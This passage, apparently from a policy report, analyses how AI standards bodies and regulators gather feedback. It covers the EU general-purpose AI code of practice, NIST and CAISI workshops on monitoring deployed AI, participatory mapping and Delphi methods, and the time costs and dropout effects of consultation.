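The final text kept the four compulsory risks. Companies now also have to list other systemic risks that their model could pose, starting from five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. A company can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but only after going through this process.

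The protest probably had some effect, since the change follows it so closely. The change added a duty to look at the subject but kept the narrower list that the companies preferred. The participants never rated the risks or voted on them, so nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would have kept discrimination on the list. The chairs could have found out with a short questionnaire before the third draft. The result would not have bound them, but they would have had to explain a decision that went against it.

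### Complaints about the code

The sharpest complaint was about access to the chairs. The AI Office invited the companies that build general-purpose models to separate workshops with them. It had announced this from the start, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to those companies, and promised to share minutes with the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a similar campaign group, objected that developers could talk with the chairs while most civil society groups had to hope that enough people voted for their questions.

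The AI Office had a reasonable case for holding such meetings, because only the developers know some of the facts the chairs needed, such as how long a thorough evaluation takes and which records a company already keeps. But a company can use the same meeting to argue for a weaker duty, and the other participants can't correct a claim they haven't heard. Detailed minutes help if they come out early enough for people to respond before the next draft.

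After March 2025, commenters had no further draft to respond to. Once the last comment window closed, the chairs revised the text for more than three months and published the result as final. They reduced the commitments on safety and security from 16 to 10, partly by merging and tidying, but they also changed some of the substance, including the list of risks. A short final window for reporting serious errors would have let outsiders check the new wording, although it would have further delayed a text that was already late.

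Several companies also objected to the code's substance, saying that it demanded more than the Act did, especially on testing by outsiders. A group of researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton urged the Commission to keep such testing. The final text asks developers to use independent evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is similar to another that has already proved safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

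Publishers, musicians and other copyright holders attacked the third draft from the other side, and some said they would rather have no code at all. Complaints from both sides are poor evidence that the chairs found a fair balance, because both sides have a reason to complain whatever the text contains, and a loud complaint is an easy way to influence the next draft.

### Who set the questions and who held the pen

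| | NIST's documentation draft | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | NIST, after asking the public about four topics | EU lawmakers and the AI Office, before the participants met |
| Who wrote the text | Two named authors for NIST | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who could comment | Anyone | Registered participants, about 1,000 |
| Who decides what happens to it | INCITS/AI and SC 42 | The Commission and EU governments, which judged the code adequate in August 2025 |
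| How people learned what became of their comments | Notes in the draft, or comparing versions | The chairs' introductions and meetings, or comparing versions |

Both processes were iterative, and the organisers kept control of the text. Participants had the most influence over details, such as how strong a verb was or which list a risk appeared on, and much less over scope. NIST left out whole systems despite interest in them, and participants in the EU process could not add a fifth working group.

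Independent chairs help when the organiser has an interest in the result, as the Commission did because it would later enforce the Act. But their independence didn't make the chairs more accountable to participants. A participant who disliked a decision had no vote and no right of appeal, while a national body in SC 42 has both.

The last row would be the easiest to improve. NIST already gives its reviewers an optional template for their comments. It could add the decision column from the ISO and IEC form, fill it in and publish the result. With as many participants as the EU had, the chairs could group similar comments and answer each group once, saying, for example, how many people wanted discrimination back on the compulsory list, what their best argument was and why the chairs disagreed. This would also help SC 42 when it receives a zero draft, because its members could see which objections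 NIST had already considered and whether a missing clause was left out deliberately or by mistake.

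## Workshops, from set panels to categories built by participants

Workshop participants can respond to each other instead of sending separate comments to an organiser. Some workshops give them as little control over the topics as a questionnaire does, while others let them choose nearly everything. Published accounts usually make clear who chose the topics, but few include a test of whether that choice improved the results.

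### A programme of 13 panels

One of NIST's workshops on its AI Risk Management Framework had a very fixed format. The agenda lists 13 panels, each with a title, a moderator and two to five speakers. Four of the panels covered the framework's four functions, which are map, measure, manage and govern. Speakers could say that two functions overlapped or that the framework needed a fifth, but NIST had scheduled no session for revising the functions.

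An organiser who sets the programme can make sure that different kinds of expert speak. The panel on measuring risk, for example, had speakers from Anthropic, a university and the Pentagon's AI centre. But the organiser also chooses who sums up. After the panels on the framework, five of their moderators gave a "workshop synthesis", chaired by a NIST official. The moderators had presumably listened closely to their own panels, but NIST had picked them too, and the agenda has no session in which the audience could draw up a different summary.

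A draft text can set an agenda just as firmly. In January 2026, NIST held a workshop on a preliminary draft of its guidance for managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026) that participants raised the need for consistent AI terms and the question of how stable the guidance would be over time. Having a draft lets participants make precise objections like these, but gives them less reason to ask whether the agency should have written something else.

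### Three workshops on monitoring AI systems

In spring 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute, soon to be renamed CAISI, held three online workshops that gave participants more freedom. It wanted to know how organisations monitor AI systems after release, when people use them in ways that no test covered. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshops and the accompanying literature review.

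Two of the workshops were small and by invitation only. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, and the other had 26 from universities, civil society and industry. Both groups answered six questions, which in shortened form were:

1. What open questions do you have about monitoring AI systems after release?
2. What would be useful to track, even if nobody knows how to do it yet?
3. What do people monitor today, and what are the gaps?
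4. What are the critical barriers?
5. What concerns do you have about how monitoring works now or may work in future?
6. What questions remain?

CAISI set the questions, but participants had far more room in their answers than a rating scale allows. They could use the first and last questions to raise subjects that CAISI had not thought of.

The third workshop had 157 attendees, who worked in moderated breakout groups. They first listed what they would want to monitor and sorted it into their own categories, before the moderators showed them CAISI's draft categories. They then tried to place each item in one of CAISI's categories or mark it "N/A", and afterwards said whether any category was missing or redundant. In a second round, they named specific things to measure and the obstacles they faced.

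This order is good because people who see a list first tend to overlook what it leaves out, as the mechanics did with the incomplete fault tree. However, CAISI collected the answers in shared online documents, so early entries may have influenced later ones, which private lists would have prevented.

CAISI staff drafted one set of categories from an initial 23 papers. They also gave the abstracts to three language models, asked each for a set of categories, and used the results to revise their own. Staff told the models in the prompt that about six categories should be enough, and the final version has six. That may be a coincidence, but Rao and colleagues do not publish the draft categories or the ones participants made, so outsiders cannot tell whether participants would have chosen a different number.

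After the workshops, two reviewers sorted all the participants' statements by theme, a method called thematic coding. CAISI had made no recordings, so they worked from the hosts' notes, the chat logs and the shared documents. Both reviewers also read all the feedback on the draft categories, and CAISI revised the categories in response. These are the final six:

| Type of monitoring | Question |
|---|---|
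| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

Somebody other than the participants probably worded at least one of these questions. In a footnote to the large-scale impacts category, Rao and colleagues cite the White House's AI Action Plan as promoting "human flourishing". The plan came out in July 2025, two months after the last workshop.

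Rao and colleagues do not report how often the two reviewers put a statement in the same category, a common check on this kind of coding. They could also have reported how many items participants marked "N/A". With 3 items in 100 marked, the draft would have covered nearly everything participants cared about, but with 30 in 100 it would have needed new categories.

The number of participants is also unclear. The attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250. They may have counted people who registered but did not come, or NIST's own staff. The number of different people could even be below 216, if some attended two workshops. The discrepancy hardly affects the categories, but the right total is needed to calculate what share of participants raised a concern.

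Rao and colleagues also found that human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, and they suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. But they counted statements for the workshops and papers for the literature, so five remarks about human factors by one participant count five times, while a paper with five passages about them counts once. The suggestion may still be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

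Three people from outside NIST reviewed drafts of the report, which is a useful safeguard when organisers summarise their own workshops. But two of the three had written or co-written three of the five papers that the literature search started from, so they may have been less likely than other experts to question how CAISI framed the subject.

The open format was most useful when participants questioned the terms. One asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" A survey about how often developers should monitor their systems would have missed this and combined answers from people with different activities in mind. Rao and colleagues list the distinction as an open question, so anyone writing a standard on monitoring knows to define the term first.

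### Methods that give participants more control

In an Open Space meeting, which has no moderator, the organiser names a broad theme and the participants propose topics, sign up for discussion groups, and leave a group when they have nothing more to learn or contribute. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation of a new European eHealth solution* describes using this format in six countries to discuss a digital tool for survivors of childhood cancer, with a target of 20 to 75 people per centre. A Rwandan project against malaria held two such meetings, with 62 and 82 participants, according to *Community mobilization for malaria elimination*.

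The organiser still controls the theme. *Using an intervention mapping approach* explains that the Rwandan project's first meeting was about reducing malaria and its second was about eliminating it. Someone who thought clean water was more urgent could have raised it only as a malaria topic. The project's team chose Open Space because it was new to public health, needed few resources, and might help shy people by letting them move between small groups. These reasons are sensible, but none is evidence that the format produces better ideas than an ordinary meeting. In standards work, there is also a risk that a dull but necessary topic, such as how to keep test records, may attract nobody.

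In participatory systems mapping, a group draws a diagram of what it believes about causes and effects. Suppose participants think that AI incidents lead to public scrutiny, that scrutiny makes developers test more, and that more testing reduces incidents. They would draw three arrows in a circle, mark the first two with a plus and the last with a minus, and see that the loop tends to correct itself. They might then ask what could break the loop, such as a developer who keeps incidents secret.

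Group model building is a structured version of this, in which facilitators lead the group through scripted exercises. *Application of group model building in implementation research* (Estrada-Magbanua, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common ones. Participants sketch graphs of how the problem has changed over time. They write down everything that affects it, and the facilitators stick the answers on a wall and group them. The participants then link the causes with arrows and place sticky dots next to the ones they think matter most. The result may remain a diagram or become a computer simulation. In the 72 health studies the paper reviews, the median number of participants was 15, and sessions lasted four hours on average.

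Collaborative argument mapping, which xpe also recommended to NIST, deals with reasons instead of causes. One participant writes a claim, such as "developers should repeat dangerous-capability tests every month", and others add reasons for and against it. Participants can also object to each reason. The finished map shows which objections nobody has answered, which could help a committee that keeps returning to the same dispute. The committee would still need to estimate how likely a harm is, because the map would not show that.

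These methods often give participants less control than their names suggest. *Participatory systems mapping* (Blake, Rigby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 health studies. Groups started from a blank page in 65 of them and from a preliminary map in 41. The review found no study in which participants drew the map by themselves. Researchers or moderators drew it alone in 52 studies and with participants in 37, and the other papers did not make clear who drew it.

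Participants had even less say over the problem being studied. *The use of participatory systems mapping as a research method* (van den Akker, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 57 studies of long-term diseases and their causes. In eight, the starting point came from discussions with participants, and in another eight, defining the goal was part of the exercise. In most of the rest, the research team decided the problem.

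Starting from the organiser's map leaves more time for discussion, but participants may accept too much of the map. In *Building a Systems Map*, the organisers sent out their own map two weeks before a series of online workshops and asked participants what they would add, change or remove. The participants sent no queries in advance, perhaps because the material was clear or because few people had read it. An organiser could test how much a ready-made map influences people by giving it to half the groups and a blank page to the others.

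### What evaluations outside AI found

Estrada-Magbanua and colleagues also recorded which benefits each study of group model building reported:

| Reported result | Studies, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Participants gained insight | 72 |
| Participants reached consensus | 43 |
| Communication improved | 39 |
| The work influenced policies, programmes or action plans | 23 |
| An organisation or system changed | 14 |
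| Participants changed their behaviour | 11 |
| The changes to the organisation or system had good results | 9 |

It seems unlikely that the method produces insight every time. Studies of workshops that produced none are probably less likely to reach a journal, and the people who ran a workshop usually write the paper about it. Only 11 of the 72 studies reported checking whether the workshops had gone as planned. The results in the lower rows of the table matter more to a standards body, but fewer studies reported them. Some of the changes may have come after publication, though, because new policies can take years.

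Other reviews found even less evaluation. Only 4 of the 123 studies that Blake and colleagues reviewed formally asked participants what they thought of the process. In the review by van den Akker and colleagues, 48 of the 57 studies had no evaluation. Participants in the other nine said they had learned about the problem and about each other's views, but some doubted that the map would lead to action, especially when powerful people had not supported the work. Some found the method stimulating, while others found it too complex. Van den Akker and colleagues also cite a 2002 review of 107 cases of group model building, which was rated more efficient than the usual methods in only 34 cases.

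Estrada-Magbanua and colleagues describe a three-hour workshop that shows both why letting participants reframe a problem is attractive and why the result is hard to judge. The participants were parents and young people in a public housing development in Los Angeles, and the organisers had funding for a programme on drug use and risky sex. The young people were more concerned about household duties and police presence, and the parents about declining respect and the different languages spoken at home. Neither group mentioned drugs or sex, so the team instead planned a bilingual meditation programme for families and a separate programme on the effects of policing.

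Supporters of participant control hope for this kind of correction, but the team had not yet evaluated the new programmes. Teenagers also may not want to talk about drugs or sex at a workshop with their parents, so their silence is weak evidence that these problems were minor. Company staff at an AI workshop could be just as reluctant to mention a failure in front of a regulator or a competitor.

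In one of the few experiments that go beyond single cases, Gerrits et al. (2017) worked with a public organisation to test two shortcuts in group model building. The client, rather than outside experts, made the preliminary model, and the group consisted of similar people rather than a mixture. The results were worse on most measures. This is a warning against simply handing the first draft to participants, but the experiment combined the two shortcuts, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the worse results.

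Gutschmidt, Lantow and colleagues (2022), in *Participatory modeling from a stakeholder perspective*, tested whether people need to build a model together to feel that it is theirs. Participants in groups of five either worked together on a diagram of a business process or each worked one-on-one with a modelling expert. The expert then revised the diagram and showed it to them at a second meeting. Those who had worked one-on-one rated the diagram's quality higher, but the two kinds of group did not differ in how strongly they felt it was theirs.

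This complicates the claim that people support what they helped to frame. Taking part may still matter. Gutschmidt and colleagues cite four earlier cases in which employees who had joined modelling meetings felt more ownership than those who had not, although those who joined may have cared more from the start. But a series of interviews might build as much support for a standard as a joint workshop. The experiment is less informative about accuracy, because participants rated the quality themselves.

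Most of the favourable evidence still comes from cases with no comparison group, so an enthusiastic client or a talented facilitator could explain a success as well as the method could. McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues raise this problem in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* They designed a controlled comparison of 13 groups that used the method and 13 that did not. CAISI's large workshop had 157 attendees, which would have been enough for a similar design with six people in each group.

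Organisers who cannot run an experiment can at least measure how participants' views change. For *Understanding Food Insecurity in Westminster, UK*, researchers anonymously asked participants before and after the workshops which factors affect food insecurity and what actions to take. AI workshops could easily do the same. The answers would show what participants had learned, but not whether they learned it from drawing the map or from talking to each other.

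### Questions and concepts supplied by AI experts

AI researchers have also tried having experts supply the questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi study to set a research agenda for its field. Forecasts from that time are out of date, but the procedure is still a good example of an open first round, which the experiments on Delphi skipped.

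Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered four open questions about what researchers should study and how. One question was whether forecasting AI progress is, or could be, a well-defined research topic, so experts could reject the premise of the exercise, an option the survey on risk thresholds never directly offered. The four facilitators removed duplicates, grouped related answers and sent the result back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then scored each research question from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. Their priorities included how to check forecasts before all the outcomes are known and how to make forecasts useful for decisions.

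The facilitators had more influence than one might expect with open questions. They ranked the groups of questions by how much they thought each would interest the experts, and the experts saw this ranking before scoring. A question near the top may have scored higher partly because of its position. Giving each expert a different random order would have prevented this.

Counting new questions is also easier than judging which are worth asking. The 12 people who scored the list had helped to write it, so their scores mostly show what they still favoured after seeing each other's suggestions. A better test would be to check some years later which questions had led to useful research. CAISI could similarly check whether the gaps participants named in 2025 contributed to later AI incidents.

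Two members of the forecasting team later joined a project to build a shared model of AI risk. Before asking anyone for probabilities, the project's researchers planned to check whether experts were using the same concepts. Each expert would sort cards with AI safety terms into whatever groups seemed useful and explain the groupings. Experts could add missing terms or put copies of a card in several groups. The researchers would then compare the groupings to see where the experts thought about the field differently.

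At the planning stage, the researchers had tried card sorting only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results without a long description. Still, it could be a good first step for a workshop like CAISI's, because it would record each expert's own categories before a colleague or moderator could influence them. The organiser could then show the group where the categories conflict.

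### Closed workshops and their summaries

On 3 December 2024, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, held a closed workshop on AI safety testing. In small groups, over 20 people from more than six countries discussed four set topics: identifying risks, testing for them, reducing them and monitoring new ones. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

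In their summary, the hosts write that formal testing standards "may be premature" and that different approaches should develop first. They don't say how many participants thought so, and they warn that participants do not necessarily endorse the whole summary. They also call for clear thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold is hard to apply without an agreed test, so the two recommendations may have come from different people. The anonymity rule makes it easier for officials and company staff to speak freely, but it also means that nobody can check this with the speakers.

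The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises a meeting that the research institute held for the US agency's staff. Some participants objected to the kind of question that governments ask at such sessions. They suggested that governments examine how AI and the debate about its safety affect who holds power, instead of asking civil society groups to list the harms of AI. This criticism may have been easier to report because the host, not the agency, wrote the summary.

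The Singapore hosts could have made their summary much more informative by splitting it into separate statements before publishing it and asking each participant to agree or disagree anonymously. Readers would then know whether 3 people or 18 thought that testing standards were premature.

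## What feedback costs organisers and participants

A poll like that would have taken the participants in Singapore very little time. People in a Dutch Delphi study took about 34 seconds per question, and at that rate 20 statements would have taken each participant about 11 minutes. Most feedback is far more expensive, and much of the expense never appears in the organiser's budget because participants bear it.

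### What each side spends

Organisers recruit people, prepare questions or a draft, run meetings, summarise the answers, deal with comments and redraft. Participants read the material, answer and sometimes travel. In some countries they also pay a fee to join the national standards committee. An expert who speaks for a company or campaign group usually has to agree a position with colleagues before answering, which can take longer than writing the answer.

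The EPA task force estimated the time and money needed for four ways of consulting experts, as of 2011:

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments | 30–90 days | "Limited" |
| Peer review by letter | 1–4 months | About $25,000 |
| Peer review by a formal panel | 4–12 months, plus about 8 months to set up the committee | About $250,000 |
| Expert elicitation | 8 months to 2 years | $250,000 to $2 million |

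The task force cautioned that the four methods serve different purposes, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. Public comment is also the only one in which the people consulted define the problem themselves. The "limited" label for the resources it needs seems to cover only the agency's own, not commenters' time. If a thousand people each spend a day on a comment, together they spend about four working years.

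*Capturing the complexity of healthcare for people with Down syndrome* (2020), a Dutch study by van den Driessen Mareeuw, Coppus and colleagues, measured the burden of giving feedback on participants. Its panel of 33 health professionals and two representatives of patient groups discussed how to measure the quality of care.

| Round | Questions | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 55 minutes | 114 minutes |
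| 2 | 110 | 52 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 3 | 54 | 25 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 4 | 23 | 14 minutes | 48 minutes |

The four averages add up to just under two and a half hours. The slowest people took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as the average, so if an invitation quotes only the average, some of the people who accept it will need longer than they expected.

The participants preferred to do most of the work in one day, so the team ran the last three rounds on 30 May 2018. This way, participants didn't have to get back into the subject each time. But the organisers had to write most of the later questions in advance, guessing how people would answer, which gave the panel less chance to influence those questions. The organisers also had to meet between rounds to analyse the results.

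Interviews take more staff time per expert. For *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2017), Kantor, Egan and colleagues interviewed eight experts by telephone for 30 to 60 minutes each, usually with two researchers on the line. Each hour of interviewing therefore took about two hours of staff time, plus the time to transcribe and edit the notes.

The first AI Act standard took a little over three years. An expert who served on a standards committee for three years, at four hours a week for 45 weeks a year, would spend 540 hours on it, more than 200 times what the average member of the Dutch panel spent.

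### Counting the answers in the 272-expert study

In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave two five-part distributions and 28 ratings for each risk they assessed. The ratings covered the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors, and the responsibility of each kind of actor. Someone who assessed all 24 risks would have completed 48 distributions and 672 ratings. At the Dutch panel's pace, those 720 answers would take nearly seven hours. They could take longer, because choosing five numbers that must add up to 100 needs more thought than giving one rating, or less time, because people can fill in a row of similar ratings quickly.

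The team avoided this by asking experts to rate only the risks in their own fields. The 272 experts claimed 2,296 areas of expertise between them, or about 8.4 each. The average expert therefore faced about 17 distributions and 236 ratings, which would take 2.4 hours at the same pace.

Pre-filling the earlier answers saved more work. Without it, the average expert would have had to give about 760 answers over three rounds. If experts changed a tenth of their answers in each later round, pre-filling reduced that to about 300. But it also makes leaving an answer alone much easier than reconsidering it, so experts may leave a rating unchanged because they are busy rather than because they are sure. An organiser could test this by clearing a few randomly chosen answers and comparing how often experts change those with how often they change the pre-filled ones.

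Pre-filling also doesn't save any reading. A sample page for one risk included 12 comments from other panel members, as well as the charts and the summary. Participants who read everything on each of their eight or so risks probably spent more time reading than answering in the later rounds.

### The hours in a three-draft consultation

A public consultation works differently because everyone has to read a long text but only some people reply. Suppose 1,000 people, about as many as worked on the EU code of practice, take part in a consultation on three drafts. The other figures are illustrative assumptions. Each participant takes two hours to read a draft. One in five sends comments, spending another six hours writing them and clearing them with an employer. These 200 people make ten comments each, and the organiser's staff take 15 minutes to read, sort and answer each comment. Redrafting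 takes 300 hours.

For each draft, participants spend 2,000 hours reading and 1,200 hours commenting. The organiser spends 500 hours on comments and 300 on redrafting. Over three drafts, participants spend 9,600 hours and the organiser 2,400, for a total of 12,000. At $100 an hour, the consultation costs $1.2 million, of which only $240,000 appears in the organiser's accounts.

To see which assumption matters most, we can double each one while holding the others fixed:

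| Assumption | Starting value | Extra hours for participants | Extra hours for the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a draft | 2 hours | 6,000 | 0 |
| Share of participants who comment | 20% | 3,600 | 1,500 |
| Time to write and clear comments | 6 hours | 3,600 | 0 |
| Comments per commenter | 10 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Time to handle a comment | 15 minutes | 0 | 1,500 |
| Time to redraft | 300 hours | 0 | 900 |

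Reading adds the most hours to the total because all 1,000 participants have to do it. An organiser can reduce reading time by marking what has changed since the last draft, which would take perhaps a few days. If this cut each participant's reading time to half an hour for each of the second and third drafts, participants would save 3,000 hours, a quarter of the total.

The organiser's hours depend mainly on the number of comments and the time each one takes. A short deadline means more people have to share the work. The chairs of the EU code had three weeks between the end of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. At the rates assumed here, handling the comments and redrafting in that time would have taken nearly seven people working full time.

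The six-hour estimate for writing and clearing comments is the least certain figure. A researcher who answers only for herself may need one hour, while an association that consults 50 member companies may need a hundred.

### Who leaves when the burden rises

The best evidence on attrition comes from medicine. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, analysed 31 Delphi studies about which outcomes clinical trials should measure. In 25 of them, at least 80% of the people invited to the second round of voting completed it, but in one study only 45% did. The response rate was on average 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra questions, and about four points lower for every 50 extra panel members.

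The link with length is plausible, but this was not an experiment, so something else could explain it. For example, a long questionnaire may cover a broad subject, so that each participant cares about less of it. The pattern for large panels also has exceptions. The biggest study invited 678 people to the second round and kept 86% of them.

The same analysis found no significant link between the number of rounds and the response rate. This is poor evidence that extra rounds are harmless, because the analysis covered only answers to the second round and so missed anyone who dropped out later. The estimate was also imprecise, consistent with anything from a loss of eight points per extra round to a gain of five.

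Dropout varies widely between individual studies. In *Beyond the canvas*, 107 of 120 experts completed all three rounds, and five of the nine who left before the second round cited a lack of time. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs*, whose subject is closer to standards work, 38 of the 74 people who answered the first round completed the second.

Losing people matters less if those who leave think like those who stay. In the home treatment standards project, the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed did not differ significantly. That is only mildly reassuring, because a strict test on groups of 38 and 36 people would probably have detected only a large difference. Gargon and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, which would make the panel look more united than it was.

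It is less clear whether people without professional backing leave more often. In the 31 studies, the lowest response rate was 24%, from a panel of patients or members of the public, while no panel of clinicians fell below 52%. But *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to such studies, cites a large study of cancer surgery in which similar shares of professionals (15%) and patients (17%) left between the first two rounds.

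Even moderate differences in dropout rates can change a result. Suppose a panel has 50 people from companies and 50 from civil society. Eighty percent of the company staff prefer a weaker test, as do 20% of the others, so the panel is evenly split. Faced with a long questionnaire, 10% of the company staff, whose employers pay for their time, and 40% of the others drop out. Nobody has changed their mind, but the weaker test now has the support of 42 of the remaining 75 people, or 56%.

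### Who can afford to join at all

Attrition figures don't count people who never joined, and in AI standards work non-participation may be a bigger problem than dropout. Researchers for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) asked experts about JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards. Most described barriers that they thought would prevent civil society from participating meaningfully, including the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry.

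Corporate Europe Observatory counted the committee's members for *Bias baked in* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society had 9%. Microsoft and IBM each had four members, about a third as many as all of civil society.

The European Commission's figures put industry in the minority, but they could still describe the same committee. Industry has 55% of the members if the 24 consultants count as industry, and 38% if they count as "independents".

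Small firms face a similar problem. They usually take part through a national "mirror committee", so their access depends on the conditions in their own country. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, and CEN-CENELEC have jointly led a review of those conditions since June 2023, according to the European Commission. Even where the conditions are fair, taking part uses a larger share of a small firm's time. An expert who spends 180 hours a year on a standard uses about 1% of the working time of a ten-person firm, but about 0.001% in a firm of 10,000.

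Where a meeting is held can also affect which opinions it collects. Kantor and colleagues had planned focus groups around national gatherings of cybersecurity experts, particularly in Washington, but interviewees told them that the experts who gather there tend to argue for particular positions and are some distance from daily operations. The team therefore recruited system administrators and others closer to that work, and ran the panel online.

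Some critics doubt that wider participation can solve the problem. The researchers Yeung and Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape technical standards to suit their commercial interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the Commission to take charge of politically disputed digital standards by issuing "common specifications". That would give the decision to a public body, but small organisations would still need time to read the drafts and make their case.

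### Remedies, and how well they work

Paying people is the most direct remedy for unequal capacity, but the evidence that it keeps them in a panel is weak. In *Resolving Challenges in HIV Cure–Related Research*, more than 80% of eligible participants completed each round, and those who finished all four received a bonus. But the organisers also replaced most open questions with closed ones, and many participants knew the research team, so the bonus may have made little difference. *Assessing the Content Validity of a New Patient-Reported Measure* describes a plan to pay participants after every round because earlier HIV studies had lost up to 46% of their participants between rounds. The plan doesn't show whether payment reduces dropout, which an organiser could test by offering payment to a random half of the panel.

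Funding can bring people in, even if its effect on attrition is uncertain. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes how the consumer group used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine experts from eight countries to work on AI standards. But the group first met on 28 April 2025, the month the AI Act standards were originally due. If the committees had met their deadline, the new experts would have arrived too late to change anything.

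Paying commenters can also cost less than it might seem if organisers pay only those who need it. In the three-draft example, each commenter spends 24 hours in total. Paying $100 an hour to 40 commenters who lack an employer's support would cost $96,000, or 8% of what the consultation already costs everyone involved.

If the pattern that Gargon and colleagues found is causal, cutting 50 questions from a questionnaire would keep about seven more participants in every hundred. The easiest questions to drop are those the panel has already settled. In *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, a panel of physicians judged which facilities and diagnostic tests were necessary. The panel reached agreement in the first round on 97% of the items it accepted, but needed an average of 2.45 rounds for those it rejected. Later rounds could therefore cover a much shorter list.

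*Modified Delphi Consensus to Suggest Key Elements of Stepping On*, a study of a programme to prevent falls, carried only the questions with very widely spread answers into the next round. This saves time but gives the organisers more control, because they decide which disagreements are worth another round. They could let each participant bring back one dropped question.

More detailed grading also takes more work. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria for judging companies' safety policies, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. Grading five companies takes 35 answers on the criteria, but would take 105 on the indicators. Who does the work depends on the method. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveys of outside researchers, Delphi studies that add a workshop, or audits, for which the company has to provide confidential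 information and access to key staff.

**Sampling of questions.** An organiser can keep a long list of questions and show each person a random subset. Saeri and colleagues could have asked each expert about seven of the 14 sectors, which would have cut the ratings per risk from 28 to 21. Environmental harm, which only 34 experts rated, would still have had about 17 ratings per sector, above the team's minimum of ten. The random error in each sector's average would have grown by about 40%. That seems acceptable for subjects with over 100 experts, but harder to justify for one with 34.

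With a template, the organiser doesn't have to work out which clause a comment is about. Kantor and colleagues used online spreadsheets that automatically copied each expert's answers into a master sheet, because collecting and redistributing answers by hand makes a classical Delphi study slow. A comment template also needs a box for objections to the whole approach, which the ISO and IEC form handles badly.

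Organisers can spend less time on replies by grouping similar comments. In the three-draft example, staff spend 500 hours per draft answering 2,000 comments one by one. They would need about 320 hours if they took five minutes to read and sort each comment, found 300 distinct points and spent half an hour answering each point. Replies might also save time on the next draft, because people who know why the organiser rejected a point have less reason to repeat it. An organiser could check this by counting repeated comments.

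**Machine-assisted sorting.** Language models can group comments and draft summaries in minutes, as they did for Saeri and colleagues. But a model may put an unusual comment into a familiar group, where nobody notices it. Staff could check the model's sorting against a random 200 comments sorted by hand, though that sample will probably miss a rare comment. It would be safer to also have the model list the comments that fit its groups least well, and have a person read all of them. Language models also make comments easier to write, so organisers may save time on each comment but receive so many more that their total work increases.

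### Setting the cost against the benefit

An expensive consultation can still be worthwhile if it improves the standard enough. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), which the economist Lane wrote for NIST, describes a way to assess whether it does. The report does not necessarily reflect NIST's views, and nobody has yet applied the approach to a standard.

Lane's method starts with a "theory of change", an explicit account of how the work is supposed to achieve its aim. The theory has five stages: inputs such as experts' time, the committee's activities, the published standard, its adoption, and goals such as safer or more trusted AI. Lane warns that counting the first three is not enough to measure impact. An organiser who announces that 1,000 people sent 6,000 comments has therefore described the effort that went into the consultation, but not whether it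 did any good.

The evaluator then has to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose companies that adopt a testing standard go from 20 serious incidents a year to 12, while similar companies without it go from 20 to 15. Incidents fell by eight in the first group, but they would probably have fallen by five anyway, so the standard prevented about three. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Lane points out that companies that choose to take part in standards work may differ from the rest, for example because they were already more careful.

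Someone designing a consultation learns more by comparing the same standard with and without another round of feedback. In the three-draft example, each draft takes 4,000 hours. If the comments on the third draft reveal 40 serious errors, finding each one takes 100 hours, which is well worth it if companies will rely on the text for years. If they reveal two, the organiser might have done better to pay five specialists to check the text for a week each. Organisers can collect this information by recording which comment prompted each substantive change and how serious the problem was.

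The final results may take much longer to appear. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and suggests looking at earlier signs, such as downloads, citations and whether companies' published documents follow the standard. Evaluation need not be expensive. In another field, a US task force cited by Lane recommended spending $5 million a year to evaluate a research programme with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or just over 1%. The same share of the time spent on the three-draft consultation would be about 140 hours, enough to survey participants about the time they spent and to trace a sample of the changes back to the comments that prompted them.
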